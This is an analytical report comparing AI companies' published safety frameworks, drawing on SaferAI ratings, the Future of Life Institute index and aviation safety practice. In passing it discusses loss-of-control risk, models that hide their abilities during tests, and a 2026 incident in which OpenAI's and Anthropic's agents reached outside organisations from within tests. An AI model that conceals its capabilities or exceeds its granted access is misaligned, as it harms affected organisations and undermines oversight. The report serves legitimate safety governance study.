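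xAI's framework, by contrast, hadn't changed since August 2025, but its grade dropped from D+ to D. The main criticism was much the same in both editions: a breach of xAI's thresholds doesn't clearly lead to any action. The Institute says that it grades against absolute standards and doesn't rank companies against each other. But graders may expect more as AI models become more capable or as other companies publish fuller frameworks, and a document that stands still would then lose marks.

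The panel also graded four companies without a published framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- in Summer 2026, one step below xAI, which has published a framework. Reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams and signing general safety commitments. This makes the domain a poor measure of the frameworks, though it may fairly reflect how seriously the companies take safety.

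### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch, a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman, was another general scorecard. It evaluated what leading AI companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks and tracked their technical safety research. Stein-Perlman had also worked on the 2023 comparison of company policies with UK government guidance.

AI Lab Watch is probably no longer active. The Future of Life Institute says the site was last updated on 15 September 2025, about ten months before the Summer 2026 index came out. The Institute still uses the site's research tracker, but has had to add newer work and companies that the site didn't cover. Several developers have rewritten their frameworks since September 2025, so readers can't use the site to compare the current versions.

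### Panel grades and criterion scores

A panel can judge how frameworks affect one another, which is difficult for someone who scores a single document against a checklist. For example, several developers now allow themselves to relax a requirement if their competitors don't follow a similar one. A scorer could mark each clause down for being vague. The Summer 2026 reviewers considered the clauses together and warned that they could lead to a race to the bottom, because every company can excuse itself by pointing to the others.

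Experts can also compare a policy with the company's conduct, which a scorer who read only the policy would miss. In the governance domain, the panel found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but lowered the company's grade because Meta had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other cases.

This wider evidence can distort a grade too. The Institute gives every panellist the grading sheets for all six domains, so someone grading a framework also has material on lawsuits, lobbying and military contracts. Graders could therefore mark identical frameworks differently, favouring a company with a good reputation over one whose conduct they dislike.

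The main drawback is that outsiders can't trace the grades, because the Institute publishes averages and selected comments but keeps individual grades confidential. A C could mean that every expert gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F, since both produce an average of 2.0. Alaga and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of grades for this kind of survey. The Institute could do so without revealing who gave which grade.

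A developer that disagrees with a SaferAI score can respond to the published reasoning, but it has much less reasoning to respond to if it disagrees with the panel's grade. The Index recommends changes, such as replacing Anthropic's qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, but a company can't work out how much making them would improve its grade.

| | 2024 rubric | Index, frameworks domain | SaferAI ratings |
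|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a grade or score | Seven criteria | The domain as a whole | 65 criteria |
| Evidence | Public documents, or confidential ones in an audit | Frameworks, other public sources and a company survey | Frameworks only |
| Weights | None set | Each grader decides | Fixed and published |
| Reasons available to readers | Depends on who applies it | Selected comments | Reasoning for each score |
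| Link to ISO 31000 | A footnote | Indirect, through SaferAI's indicators | Indirect, through a scheme that follows similar steps |

SaferAI's ratings and the Index's frameworks domain are less independent than their different formats suggest, because both divide risk management into the same four parts and the Summer 2026 panel drew on SaferAI's evidence. If a developer is criticised in both for lacking a measurable risk tolerance, that is partly because both include it as a criterion. Differences in how they rank companies are more likely to come from the weights, the breadth of evidence or the version of the framework than from different ideas of good risk management.

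None of these assessments tests a framework against ISO 31000 clause by clause. Alaga and colleagues mention the standard only in a footnote, noting that it has the same four main components as a typical safety framework. They draw more on other industries. Their indicator for overlapping safeguards follows a long-standing practice in nuclear power, aviation and cybersecurity, and they compare stress-testing a framework with the nuclear industry's study of worst-case accidents. But these examples are brief, and a grader could apply the whole rubric without knowing how a nuclear plant or an airline manages risk.

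The frameworks domain is the part of the Index most closely connected to established risk management, because SaferAI's indicators come from the Campos scheme. Graders choose their own weights, however, which weakens the connection. The other domains have only a slight connection to risk management. The Future of Life Institute justifies its whistleblowing indicators partly on the grounds that public whistleblowing policies are common in safety-critical industries, but indicators such as watermarking and lobbying have no counterpart in ISO 31000. A regulator who sees a D in the frameworks domain knows that several experts found the framework weak, but would have to compare the framework with the standard to find out what was missing.

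## Missing elements in how risks are identified, judged and treated

The most detailed evidence on what safety frameworks lack comes from the SaferAI ratings by Stelling and colleagues. Developers score highest on describing how they protect models from theft, and close to zero on looking for unforeseen kinds of risk and stating what probability of catastrophe they would accept.

Ziosi and colleagues' Oxford memo and the Future of Life Institute's expert panel mostly support these findings. The confirmation is weaker than three independent studies would provide, because SaferAI staff helped write the memo and supplied evidence for the panel.

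| Step | What a framework should contain | Best score | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | A process for finding unknown kinds of risk | 10% | Four developers |
| Identification | Models of how each risk leads to harm | 41% | Meta |
| Criteria | A risk tolerance in words | 75% | Meta |
| Criteria | A risk tolerance as probability and severity | 10% | Meta, OpenAI and Magic |
| Analysis and evaluation | Numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse | 10% at most | None stands out |
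| Analysis and evaluation | Reasons to believe that paired thresholds keep risk within the tolerance | 50% | Google DeepMind |
| Treatment | Security measures | 74% | Amazon |
| Treatment | Safeguards against misuse | 40% | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Treatment | Measures against loss of control | 30% | OpenAI |
| Monitoring | Checks that safeguards still work | 43% | Anthropic and OpenAI |

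### Finding risks

Most developers work from a fixed list of two to four risk areas. These usually include cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and sometimes manipulation or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people can't easily stop it.

Few developers explain why they leave other risks out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 score above 10% for this. Cohere says it excludes AI that acts or copies itself autonomously because research on how likely this is remains immature. The rating scheme requires scientific agreement before a developer drops a risk, so immature research would be a reason to keep the risk.

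No developer commits to a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. Eight score 0% on this and four score 10%. Amazon and G42 say red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none describes a deliberate search.

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, a beta version, set up a workstream to add "new or nascent categories of risk" and described its existing list as "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues found no equivalent commitment in the 2025 version. The 2023 commitment shows that a developer could do this when the field was even younger.

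Meta is a partial exception. It scores no more than 10% for open-ended discovery, but 50% for identifying new risks after release and 75% for adding them to its risk models. The higher scores reflect its threat-modelling exercises and workshops with outside experts, which Ziosi and colleagues also cite as signs of a more comprehensive process. The main weakness is that, under the framework SaferAI scored, Meta updates its risk models only when an AI model can carry out a known threat scenario from start to finish. A model that has an unexpected ability but cannot complete any of the listed scenarios might never trigger an update.

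*Risk models* are also rare. Meta publishes short scenarios, such as an AI system breaking into a fully patched corporate network and stealing its secrets for much less than criminals would charge. xAI sets out five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. Stelling and colleagues consider this the best published example of a risk model.

No developer attaches a probability or severity to its risk models. Cohere rates harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but neither applies its ratings to a step-by-step scenario. A developer could get much closer to a full risk model by combining xAI's steps with Cohere's ratings.

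The Institute's panel raised a similar complaint in the risk assessment domain. One reviewer criticised companies for an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and for not discussing how they choose which risks to assess.

### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

No framework in the SaferAI study contains a risk tolerance that combines probability and severity. On risk tolerance overall, Meta scores 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and all other companies score below 10%.

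These three developers have each written down part of a tolerance:

- *Meta* describes outcomes it wants to prevent. One is widespread economic damage to people or companies through large-scale fraud and scams. It doesn't say how much damage counts as widespread or how likely the outcome may be before Meta has to act.
- *xAI* gives a size. It is concerned with malicious uses that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It gives no figure for "non-trivial", no period of time and no tolerance for loss of control.
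- *OpenAI* reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, without saying what probability would be low enough.

An attack that killed 500 people and did little other damage would be a catastrophe by xAI's definition but not severe harm by OpenAI's. xAI's threshold is lower, but how strict a company is also depends on the probability of harm it accepts. A 10% yearly chance of 100 deaths is a larger risk than a one-in-a-million chance of 5,000, and neither company's text rules out accepting either. Two OpenAI executives could privately accept very different probabilities and both believe they were following the framework.

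Google DeepMind links its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm". It sets no acceptance criteria for misalignment because it considers its thresholds there exploratory.

Developers also don't explain how they set their risk tolerance. Nearly all score 0% for consulting outsiders on the level of risk or for justifying departures from the norms of other industries.

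Ziosi and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, and add that readers can't tell whether the same tier in two areas, such as biological weapons and automated AI research, represents the same amount of risk. They consider Anthropic one of the most open about its reasoning because it says it loosely modelled its safety levels on US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. This explains why the scale is graded, but not how much risk each grade allows.

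ISO standards allow criteria to be expressed in words, so Meta could meet the standards by defining its outcomes more precisely and adding rough levels of likelihood. These changes would not satisfy SaferAI's stricter criterion.

### Turning test results into decisions

Capability thresholds describe what a model can do, most of them loosely. A common trigger is "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon, with no definition of how much help is meaningful. Eight of the twelve developers score 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds.

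OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is one of the more exact thresholds. It is reached when a model makes it possible to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain this for several months. An outsider with the right data could check that. But the threshold measures the speed of research, and the framework does not specify how much more likely a catastrophe becomes at that speed.

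Google DeepMind, by contrast, has made some of its thresholds less specific. Version 2.0 of its framework defined the threshold for AI research as a substantial acceleration of progress and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no figure or dates. It also merged two cybersecurity thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one.

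Risk can rise even when a model stays the same, for instance if attackers become more skilled or the cost of adapting the model falls. Only Google DeepMind (50%) and Meta (25%) score above 10% for monitoring such outside changes.

#### Thresholds for safeguards

Developers are even less exact about how well their safeguards must work. OpenAI scores 75% for describing this in words. Its description covers resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), monitoring of use, and restricting some access to vetted customers, but it doesn't specify what share of jailbreaks may succeed. Meta aims to reduce risk to "moderate levels" but doesn't define moderate.

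According to Stelling and colleagues, no developer specifies a measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. xAI may be an exception, because the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grading sheets describe numerical thresholds in its August 2025 framework, one for biological and chemical risks and one for loss of control. Both apply to the risk that remains after safeguards, and xAI checks the first with a set of harmless and restricted questions. A limit on how a safeguarded model handles restricted questions is very close to a key control indicator (KCI) threshold, yet SaferAI scored that framework 10% or less on this point.

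The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem. According to the grading sheets, xAI does not tie these thresholds to any particular threat, and the panel called them "effectively non-binding".

Security is easier to specify. Google DeepMind scores 50% for numerical security thresholds because it uses RAND's graded scale of protection against theft. The company explains that thieves could use a stolen model to develop more powerful ones.

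#### Linking thresholds to risk

No developer shows that meeting its safeguard thresholds would keep residual risk within its tolerance. Google DeepMind scores highest, at 50%, for reasoning about why certain capabilities call for certain levels of security. OpenAI and Meta score 25%, and the other nine score 10% or less.

Developers without a usable risk tolerance have nothing to compare their residual risk with, so this gap partly follows from the last one. The same omission lowers more than one rating, so a developer that stated a proper tolerance could improve several scores at once. Ziosi and colleagues trace the problem to an earlier step, where estimates of likelihood and severity are missing. Reviewers for the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index also named measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards among the basic requirements that companies still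 didn't meet.

Commitments to halt if safeguards fall short are also weak. The top score for this is 50%, shared by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. OpenAI would stop developing a model at its Critical threshold, but doesn't say whether it would withdraw one that customers already use. xAI says only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risk is "material and unjustifiable".

### Safeguards

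Amazon's 74% for security is the highest score for any of the three kinds of safeguard. Amazon spends nearly three pages of its framework on security and names its encryption standards. It also uses formal methods, which are mathematical checks on how software behaves, to verify some of its protections. xAI scores 0% because it says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards".

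A cloud company can take most of this from its existing business, but not safeguards against misuse, for which no company scores above 40%.

Even the better frameworks become less detailed as the danger rises. Anthropic's 2025 policy describes the safeguards for its second safety level at length but sets only broad aims for the third. G42 specifies measures for three of its levels but not for the fourth. OpenAI explains how it would secure a model with High capability but not one with Critical capability. Readers therefore can't tell how these developers would protect their most dangerous models, which may be months or years away.

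*Measures against loss of control* have a median score of 6%. OpenAI scores highest, at 30%, for listing conditions that would make a misaligned model safe enough, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but it doesn't explain how it would achieve them. Anthropic promises to develop an affirmative case for safety but gives no plan for doing so, and Google DeepMind says it is "actively researching approaches".

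No one yet has a method that reliably guarantees a very capable model is safe, so the 6% shouldn't be read purely as neglect. But the criteria also cover steps developers can take without a breakthrough. A developer can say how far ahead of a dangerous capability it wants a method in place, but none scores above 25% for this kind of planning. It can also list the assumptions its safety argument relies on, such as that a model isn't hiding its abilities during tests. Google DeepMind scores 50% for acknowledging that such assumptions matter, while eight developers score 10% or less.

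Good security doesn't fill this gap. Encryption helps stop a thief from copying a model, but does little to stop an AI agent from misusing access its developer gave it. In the 2026 break-ins, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents reached outside organisations from within the companies' own tests.

The memo has no separate finding on loss of control. It reports more generally that developers list safeguards but rarely explain how they will implement them. The Institute's panel was harsher, giving a top grade of D+ in Summer 2026 for existential safety, a domain that covers control of very advanced AI. One reviewer objected to relying on tools that examine a model's internal workings because "detection is not prevention". Such a tool might reveal a model's dangerous aim, but someone would still have to stop the model from acting on it.

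### Monitoring after release and outside checks

A safeguard that works on release day can fail a month later if users share a new jailbreak. Anthropic and OpenAI score highest, at 43% each, for checking that safeguards keep working, while six developers score 10% or less. For its third safety level, Anthropic must specify in advance what evidence would show that a system is within the accepted range of risk, and then regularly review the system.

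On one criterion in this group, SaferAI gives Google DeepMind 75% for saying that it may update its safeguards if monitoring after release shows a need. Version 2.0 of the company's framework listed what it would monitor, including misuse incidents and the results of continued testing, and version 3.0 shortened this to "post-market monitoring". SaferAI lowered the score after the change, but 75% still looks generous because updates are optional and the statement gives no schedule for retesting safeguards.

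Watching for new kinds of risk after release is even rarer. Nine developers score 10% or less on this, so most of them have no clear way to add risks to their list based on testing before release or experience afterwards.

*Independent verification* of safeguards is mostly optional. OpenAI and G42 score highest for outside checks on misuse safeguards, but only 25%, because both reserve the right to decide whether a check takes place. Anthropic and OpenAI score highest for outside checks on security, also at 25%. xAI promised outside testing of its safeguards in February 2025, but by August it said only that it "may" give outsiders unredacted versions of its publications.

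All twelve frameworks score 0% on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. This would be one of the easiest gaps to close, since it requires no new science or extra staff.

Ziosi and colleagues credit OpenAI for its third-party stress tests, but SaferAI gives those tests low marks. Both assessments can be right, because SaferAI's criteria go beyond the ISO standards and call for mandatory checks by people who can report freely. The panel agrees with SaferAI about independence. Its reviewers noted that developers pay some of their external testers, and that OpenAI completed some external tests only after staff had been using the model widely.

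### Which gaps the 2026 revisions closed

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all revised their frameworks in the first half of 2026, after SaferAI's assessment. The grading sheets for the Institute's Summer 2026 index summarise the versions in force by 3 June. At that point OpenAI's framework still dated from April 2025 and xAI's from August 2025.

| Gap | Change by June 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
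| No process for unknown kinds of risk | Meta models threats in advance to see whether new capabilities bring new risks | Partly closed at Meta, open elsewhere |
| No probability in the risk tolerance | Anthropic has a severity figure, but no one gives a probability | Open |
| Single-level capability thresholds | Google DeepMind has a lower tier and early-warning levels | Closed at Google DeepMind |
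| Few numerical capability thresholds | Meta uses benchmark scores for some cyber risks, and Anthropic a partly numerical measure for automated research | Narrower |
| No loss-of-control risks in Meta's framework | Meta has added two outcomes and two-stage tests | Closed as a topic, with safeguards still weak |
| Weak commitments to halt | Several developers have loosened them further | Wider |

*Unknown risks.* Anthropic now describes literature reviews, expert consultation and lessons from incidents and deployed models. These could alert it to new dangers, but the grading sheets record no specific measures for discovering new areas of risk before release. Google DeepMind promises to keep assessing whether other areas deserve attention but doesn't say how. OpenAI's red teaming and bug bounties look for unknown weaknesses in its systems, a narrower task than looking for unknown kinds of catastrophe.

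*Risk tolerance.* Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which SaferAI didn't score, defines systemic risks as including more than 50 deaths from a single incident or $1 billion in damage. It bases the acceptability of residual risk on the scale and probability of harm, the two components of a risk tolerance, but gives figures only for scale.

The figures closely match California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" of such harm. The law gives developers a common figure for severity but leaves the probability vague, since "material" is no easier to measure than xAI's "non-trivial". In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" to mean far more extreme events, such as threats to humanity's existence.

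Meta's thresholds use benchmark scores for two of its three cyber outcomes. The grading sheets record no specific performance thresholds for chemical and biological risks, and a reviewer complained that Meta does not disclose its thresholds. Google DeepMind sets early-warning levels slightly below its main thresholds to signal that a model may cross one of them before the next assessment. This provides a safety margin without a numerical estimate of risk, although the main thresholds are still described in words.

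*Risk models.* Anthropic must now discuss specific threats in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. These reports may address some of SaferAI's criticisms better than its policy does, but they would earn little credit in a study that scores only frameworks.

On loss of control, the panel acknowledged Meta's new provisions and Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments as constructive attempts but judged the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate".

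### Would fixed numbers be false precision?

Developers can reply that nobody knows enough to give the numbers their critics want. In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of stable scientific consensus to rapid technological change. A company that promised to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1% couldn't reliably tell whether it had succeeded, and the public might mistake the promise for a measurement. The cybersecurity study supports this concern, since its experts disagreed widely about attackers and damage even though cyber risk is among the easier kinds to quantify.

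Fixed numerical thresholds can also cause problems. A test score that indicates danger this year may mean little once better tests or easier attacks appear. Stelling and colleagues cite an argument that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. This could happen if staff know that one more point on a test would stop a product launch. The paper also cites a warning from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that static thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards.

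These are good reasons not to demand proof that residual risk stays below a numerical limit, but they do much less to explain the other gaps. A developer doesn't need to estimate the risk of catastrophe to search for unknown risks, describe the safeguards for its most dangerous models or let outside testers publish their findings.

Some of the missing numbers are also ordinary measurements. If a filter stops 97 of 100 attacks in a specified test, the developer can report that result without false precision, as long as it doesn't present 97% as the chance of stopping the next attacker, who may try something new.

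A developer can also publish a tolerance while stating how little it knows about the actual risk. If a company set a limit of 1% a year and said its own estimates ran from 0.2% to 5%, readers would learn that it can't yet show it is within its limit. They couldn't learn this from a promise to keep risk "acceptable". OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have already chosen figures for deaths and damage, so their objection can't be to numbers in general.

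In established risk management, organisations deal with immature science by recording what they don't know and how far they can trust their information. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers tend not to mention such limits when they describe risks, and rarely explain how uncertainty affected their thresholds. If uncertainty were developers' main reason for avoiding numbers, their frameworks ought to contain a good deal about it.

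Developers need to be able to correct a badly chosen figure. Google DeepMind may have had a sound reason for removing its example of doubled research speed, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording. Anthropic, by contrast, published a long explanation when it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally.

How much flexibility is reasonable depends on what a framework is for. Vague wording does little harm in a document that a company uses to develop its own methods. It is a much bigger problem now that European and Californian law treats frameworks as a way to hold developers to account, because a regulator can't easily enforce a commitment to "sufficiently minimize" risk. If developers published provisional figures with their reasoning and a review date, they could revise the figures later and outsiders could see what had changed.

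## Missing elements in organisation and oversight, set against aviation's safety management system

A capability threshold is of little use unless someone at the company has to act when a model crosses it. Risk governance covers who that person is, who can overrule them and who checks their work. Of all the dimensions in the SaferAI ratings, risk governance has the widest gap between the median developer (20%) and the peer ceiling (75%).

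SaferAI adapted its criteria from practices in several high-risk industries, including aviation. The 65 criteria barely cover some governance elements of the safety management system (SMS) that airlines and airports use.

### The twelve elements

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, says that all twelve elements of an SMS apply to every organisation required to run one, but that a small airfield can carry them out more simply than a large airline.

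At an airport, for example, senior managers write a safety policy and the accountable executive signs it. The airport names the people responsible for safety, prepares for emergencies and keeps a manual of its procedures. Its staff look for hazards such as confusing taxiway markings, judge how serious they are and reduce the risk. They then check whether near misses are becoming rarer, assess changes before making them and look for ways to improve the safety management system. The airport also trains its staff and tells them what it has learned.

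Stelling and colleagues did not arrange their criteria by these elements, so the pairings below are approximate and some could be made differently.

| Component | Element | Closest findings in the SaferAI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy and objectives | Management commitment | Tone from the top: best 50% (Anthropic, G42, xAI and Amazon) |
| | Accountability and responsibilities | Named risk owners: best 75% (Microsoft). Management risk committee: median 0%, best 90% (G42). Board risk committee: nine developers at 10% or below, best 90% (OpenAI and Naver) |
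| | Key safety personnel | Executive risk officer: median 0%, best 75% (Anthropic). Central risk function: median 0%, best 50% (NVIDIA) |
| | Emergency response planning | Escalation procedures: five developers at 10% or below, best 75% (NVIDIA) |
| | SMS documentation | Public account of governance: four developers at 10%, best 90% (Microsoft) |
| Safety risk management | Hazard identification | Risk identification as a whole: median 16%, best 32% (OpenAI) |
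| | Risk assessment and mitigation | Risk treatment as a whole: median 21%, best 41% (Anthropic) |
| Safety assurance | Performance monitoring and measurement | Risk tracking: best 75% (OpenAI and NVIDIA). Internal audit: seven developers at 0%, best 50% (Microsoft). Challenge to management: seven at 10% or below, best 50% (OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA) |
| | Management of change | No criterion of its own |
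| | Continuous improvement of the SMS | No criterion of its own |
| Safety promotion | Training and education | No criterion of its own. Risk culture: nine developers at 10% or below, best 75% (NVIDIA) |
| | Safety communication | Protected reporting: eight developers at 10% or below, best 90% (Anthropic and G42) |

Some scores differ between the body of the paper and its appendix. For example, Microsoft scores 50% for internal audit in the body but 75% in the appendix. That difference alone is why the governance ceiling is 78% in the appendix instead of 75%.

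### Who is in charge

An SMS has an accountable executive at the top. A safety manager answers to that executive for the system's performance and provides safety services to other departments. Few AI developers identify either role so clearly. OpenAI's framework makes its "Leadership" responsible for final decisions, including accepting the remaining risk, so outsiders cannot tell who would be accountable for a bad decision. Google DeepMind named three safety and compliance councils in version 2.0 of its framework but replaced their names with "appropriate governance function" in version 3.0.

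Microsoft scores highest on naming risk owners because it delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives. Half of the developers score 10% or below on this criterion.

Of the companies assessed, only Anthropic has a dedicated executive risk officer. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and deployment decisions and oversees how the company implements its policy. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear whether the officer's job is to make risk decisions or to challenge them, two roles that SaferAI's scheme keeps apart. Aviation's twelve elements do not include a separate role for challenging risk decisions, so Anthropic's officer looks closer to meeting that standard.

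G42's *management risk committee* consists of its chief responsible AI officer, its heads of responsible AI and technology risk, and its general counsel. Meta scores 25% for mentioning a specific leadership team, and nearly every other developer scores 0%. No developer has a *central risk function* that coordinates all of its AI risk work. NVIDIA comes closest, with risk-management teams that have the authority to intervene, but it doesn't specify their roles.

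Developers do much better at describing how they decide whether to release a model. Six score 75% for their go/no-go rules, and nine score at least 50%. A reader can therefore often learn which reports are required before a launch, but not who is free to object to it.

The frameworks cover *resources* less well. In the Oxford memo, Ziosi and colleagues note that risk-management standards call for enough resources across the company, but that most frameworks are ambiguous on this or don't address it. Anthropic does make adequate resources part of its officer's job. Few frameworks would stop a company from appointing a risk officer with only two staff and no computing budget for tests.

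ICAO treats spending and decisions consistent with the safety policy as evidence of management commitment. SaferAI's scorers had only the published text to assess. xAI scored 50% for tone from the top, largely because it wrote that it takes safety seriously and described the dangers of AI, but 5% for treating risks. An aviation inspector who found a strong policy statement and almost no controls would probably doubt management's commitment.

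### Who can overrule a decision

ISO standards separate managing risk from overseeing how management does it. Ziosi and colleagues found that some AI safety frameworks only imply this separation.

OpenAI, which scores 90%, has one of the clearest oversight arrangements. Its board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from the company's leaders, and the board itself can reverse a decision. Naver also scores 90%, but its board or the board's risk management committee makes the final decision, and nobody above them reviews it. Naver's score therefore seems too high under the ISO distinction between managing risk and overseeing it.

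Anthropic scores only 25% for board oversight. Its board approves changes to the policy and receives reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, but has no designated risk committee. The company scores 75% on a separate criterion for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board. The Trust receives deployment decisions and the supporting reports before a release, which is a weaker check than the power to stop the release.

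OpenAI scores 90% for *advice* because its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do, but 50% for *challenge* to management decisions because its leaders can decide without the group. Anthropic asks for internal and outside feedback but has no standing group whose job is to challenge management. NVIDIA's 50% is based on interviews with its engineering teams about capabilities and threats. These interviews may well uncover problems, but they don't give the engineers the power to delay a product.

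*Internal audit* is the least common of the familiar corporate checks. Microsoft says its independent internal audit covers its framework, but does not make clear whether auditors examine the risks themselves or only whether staff followed the procedures. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA are among the seven developers that score 0% for it.

Developers promise outside audits more often. G42 scores 90% for annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic scores 75% for reviews about once a year, but limits them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor under those terms could confirm that Anthropic produced a capability report on time, but would have no mandate to say its conclusion was wrong. OpenAI's outside checks cover substantive matters, including security controls and stress tests of safeguards, but not whether the company follows its framework.

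Board risk committees and auditors are not separate elements of an SMS, perhaps partly because national authorities already oversee the SMS of each airline and airport. AI developers had no comparable supervisor when SaferAI scored them, and the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers only in August 2026. Until an outside authority inspects developers regularly, their boards and auditors have to do more of the checking than an airline's do.

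### Emergencies, culture and protected reporting

In aviation, an *emergency response plan* sets out how an organisation will act during and after a serious unplanned event. ICAO's sample guidance includes checklists, training and exercises. Among AI developers, NVIDIA comes closest to this, committing to regular safety drills that test its emergency plans. Anthropic promises procedures for pausing training, responding to security incidents and restricting access to a model, but Stelling and colleagues quote no commitment to rehearse them.

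xAI describes its response to an incident in more detail than most, then makes each step optional. In February 2025 it committed to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August it said only that it "may notify" them.

The SMS element also concerns coordination, since an airline, an airport and air traffic control all have to act after a crash. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents needed similar coordination, because the affected systems belonged to other organisations. Pausing the model could be only part of the response, and the developer also had to reach the victims and give them the information they needed to repair the damage. SaferAI's criterion includes defined escalation procedures, but a company could meet much of it with a purely internal plan.

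*Risk culture* receives little attention. NVIDIA scores 75% for building awareness of risk into the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers. xAI gets 50%, in part for saying it might survey employees about important future developments in AI. Nine developers score 10% or below.

*Protected reporting* is uneven, though the best commitments are strong. Under the policy SaferAI scored, Anthropic's staff can anonymously report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about the officer go to one or more board members. The policy protects reporters from retaliation, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Microsoft and xAI score 75%. OpenAI has a policy for raising concerns but loses marks because its framework does not commit to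 non-retaliation.

Aviation mechanics are supposed to report hazards such as a worn part, whether or not anyone has broken a rule, whereas Anthropic's commitment on staff reporting covers failures to comply with its policy. If an engineer found that a safety filter performs badly in Portuguese, and the policy contained no requirement about languages, the commitment wouldn't cover the problem. Developers probably have other ways to report such a hazard, such as an ordinary bug report, but a framework that mentions only breaches doesn't establish that those reports reach anyone responsible for catastrophic risk. NVIDIA comes closer to aviation practice by using interviews to look for early warning signs.

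### What the 65 criteria leave out

Three elements of aviation's safety management system have no criterion of their own in the SaferAI ratings, and a fourth is only partly covered. So a developer could score very well and still have large gaps by aviation's standards.

#### Management of change

New equipment or procedures can introduce hazards into a previously safe operation, so organisations with an SMS assess changes before making them. Copenhagen Airport, one of ICAO's examples, puts every change through a documented risk assessment.

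SaferAI covers changes in a model's capabilities well. Several of its criteria assess whether a developer repeats its tests as a model grows or as new techniques make it more capable. They don't cover changes to the company or to how it uses a model. For example, a developer might give an existing model permission to run code on its internal servers, merge its safety team into a product team, or move its monitoring to a new supplier. Each of these could raise the risk without changing the model's test scores.

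Another missing element is the management of changes to the framework itself. Stelling and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind and xAI for weakening commitments without a change log or clear justification. The companies' scores fell because the new texts were weaker, and under these criteria they would have fallen just as far if the companies had published careful reasons for the changes.

#### Performance measurement

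The key risk indicators and key control indicators in the SaferAI scheme measure a model and its safeguards, whereas an SMS measures the organisation's safety performance. An airline might track unstable landing approaches per thousand flights and overdue safety actions, and set targets for both.

An AI developer could do the same with the number of serious incidents, the time it takes to fix a reported jailbreak, or the share of tests that finish before a launch decision. SaferAI's nearest criterion covers risk tracking and monitoring. OpenAI's 75% score reflects its investment in precise capability tests, and NVIDIA's reflects its repository of hazards linked to company assets. Both are useful, but neither would show whether a safety team was meeting its deadlines.

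Aviation authorities also grade how well an SMS works in practice. This requires more than checking which elements are present, and a published framework does not contain enough evidence for it.

#### Continuous improvement

All twelve developers describe how they will update their frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues point out that, under risk-management standards, an organisation should also keep improving the suitability, adequacy and effectiveness of its whole system for managing risk. A developer that rewrites its thresholds twice a year is updating its framework, but to meet this broader expectation it would also have to find out whether its risk committee gets reports in time to use them, and change the process if it doesn't.

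Microsoft commits to reviewing its framework every six months. SaferAI credits this under external reporting on governance, so Microsoft earns marks for disclosing the review but gets no separate credit for what the review achieves.

#### Training

Scorers gave Anthropic some credit under risk culture for mandatory information security training. This training helps protect a model from theft, but doesn't teach staff to recognise a new dangerous capability or decide when a test result should stop a launch. Aviation pairs training with communication, which can be very simple. ICAO's examples include a poster of key safety principles from the airline Flybe, for staff who might not read the full policy. AI safety frameworks are long and change often, so the people who build the models may need something similar.

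### Why is the governance gap so wide?

Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI developers could address gaps in governance by adopting the risk officers, audits and board committees that older industries already use, but that risk analysis may have no existing methods to copy.

The criterion scores fit this reading quite well. On 16 of the 20 governance criteria, at least one developer scores 75% or more, compared with only three of the 15 criteria in risk analysis and evaluation. The result doesn't depend on G42, whose framework SaferAI helped write. Without G42's scores, the governance ceiling would fall from 75% to about 70%, mostly because the best score for a management risk committee would drop from 90% to 25%.

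The gap varies a great deal within governance. The figures below follow from the scores in the paper's appendix.

| Group of criteria | Weight within governance | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board and other oversight | 20% | 3% | 83% | 80 |
| Audit | 20% | 15% | 83% | 68 |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 14% | 69% | 55 |
| Culture | 10% | 18% | 72% | 54 |
| Transparency | 5% | 37% | 85% | 48 |
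| Decision-making | 25% | 34% | 79% | 45 |

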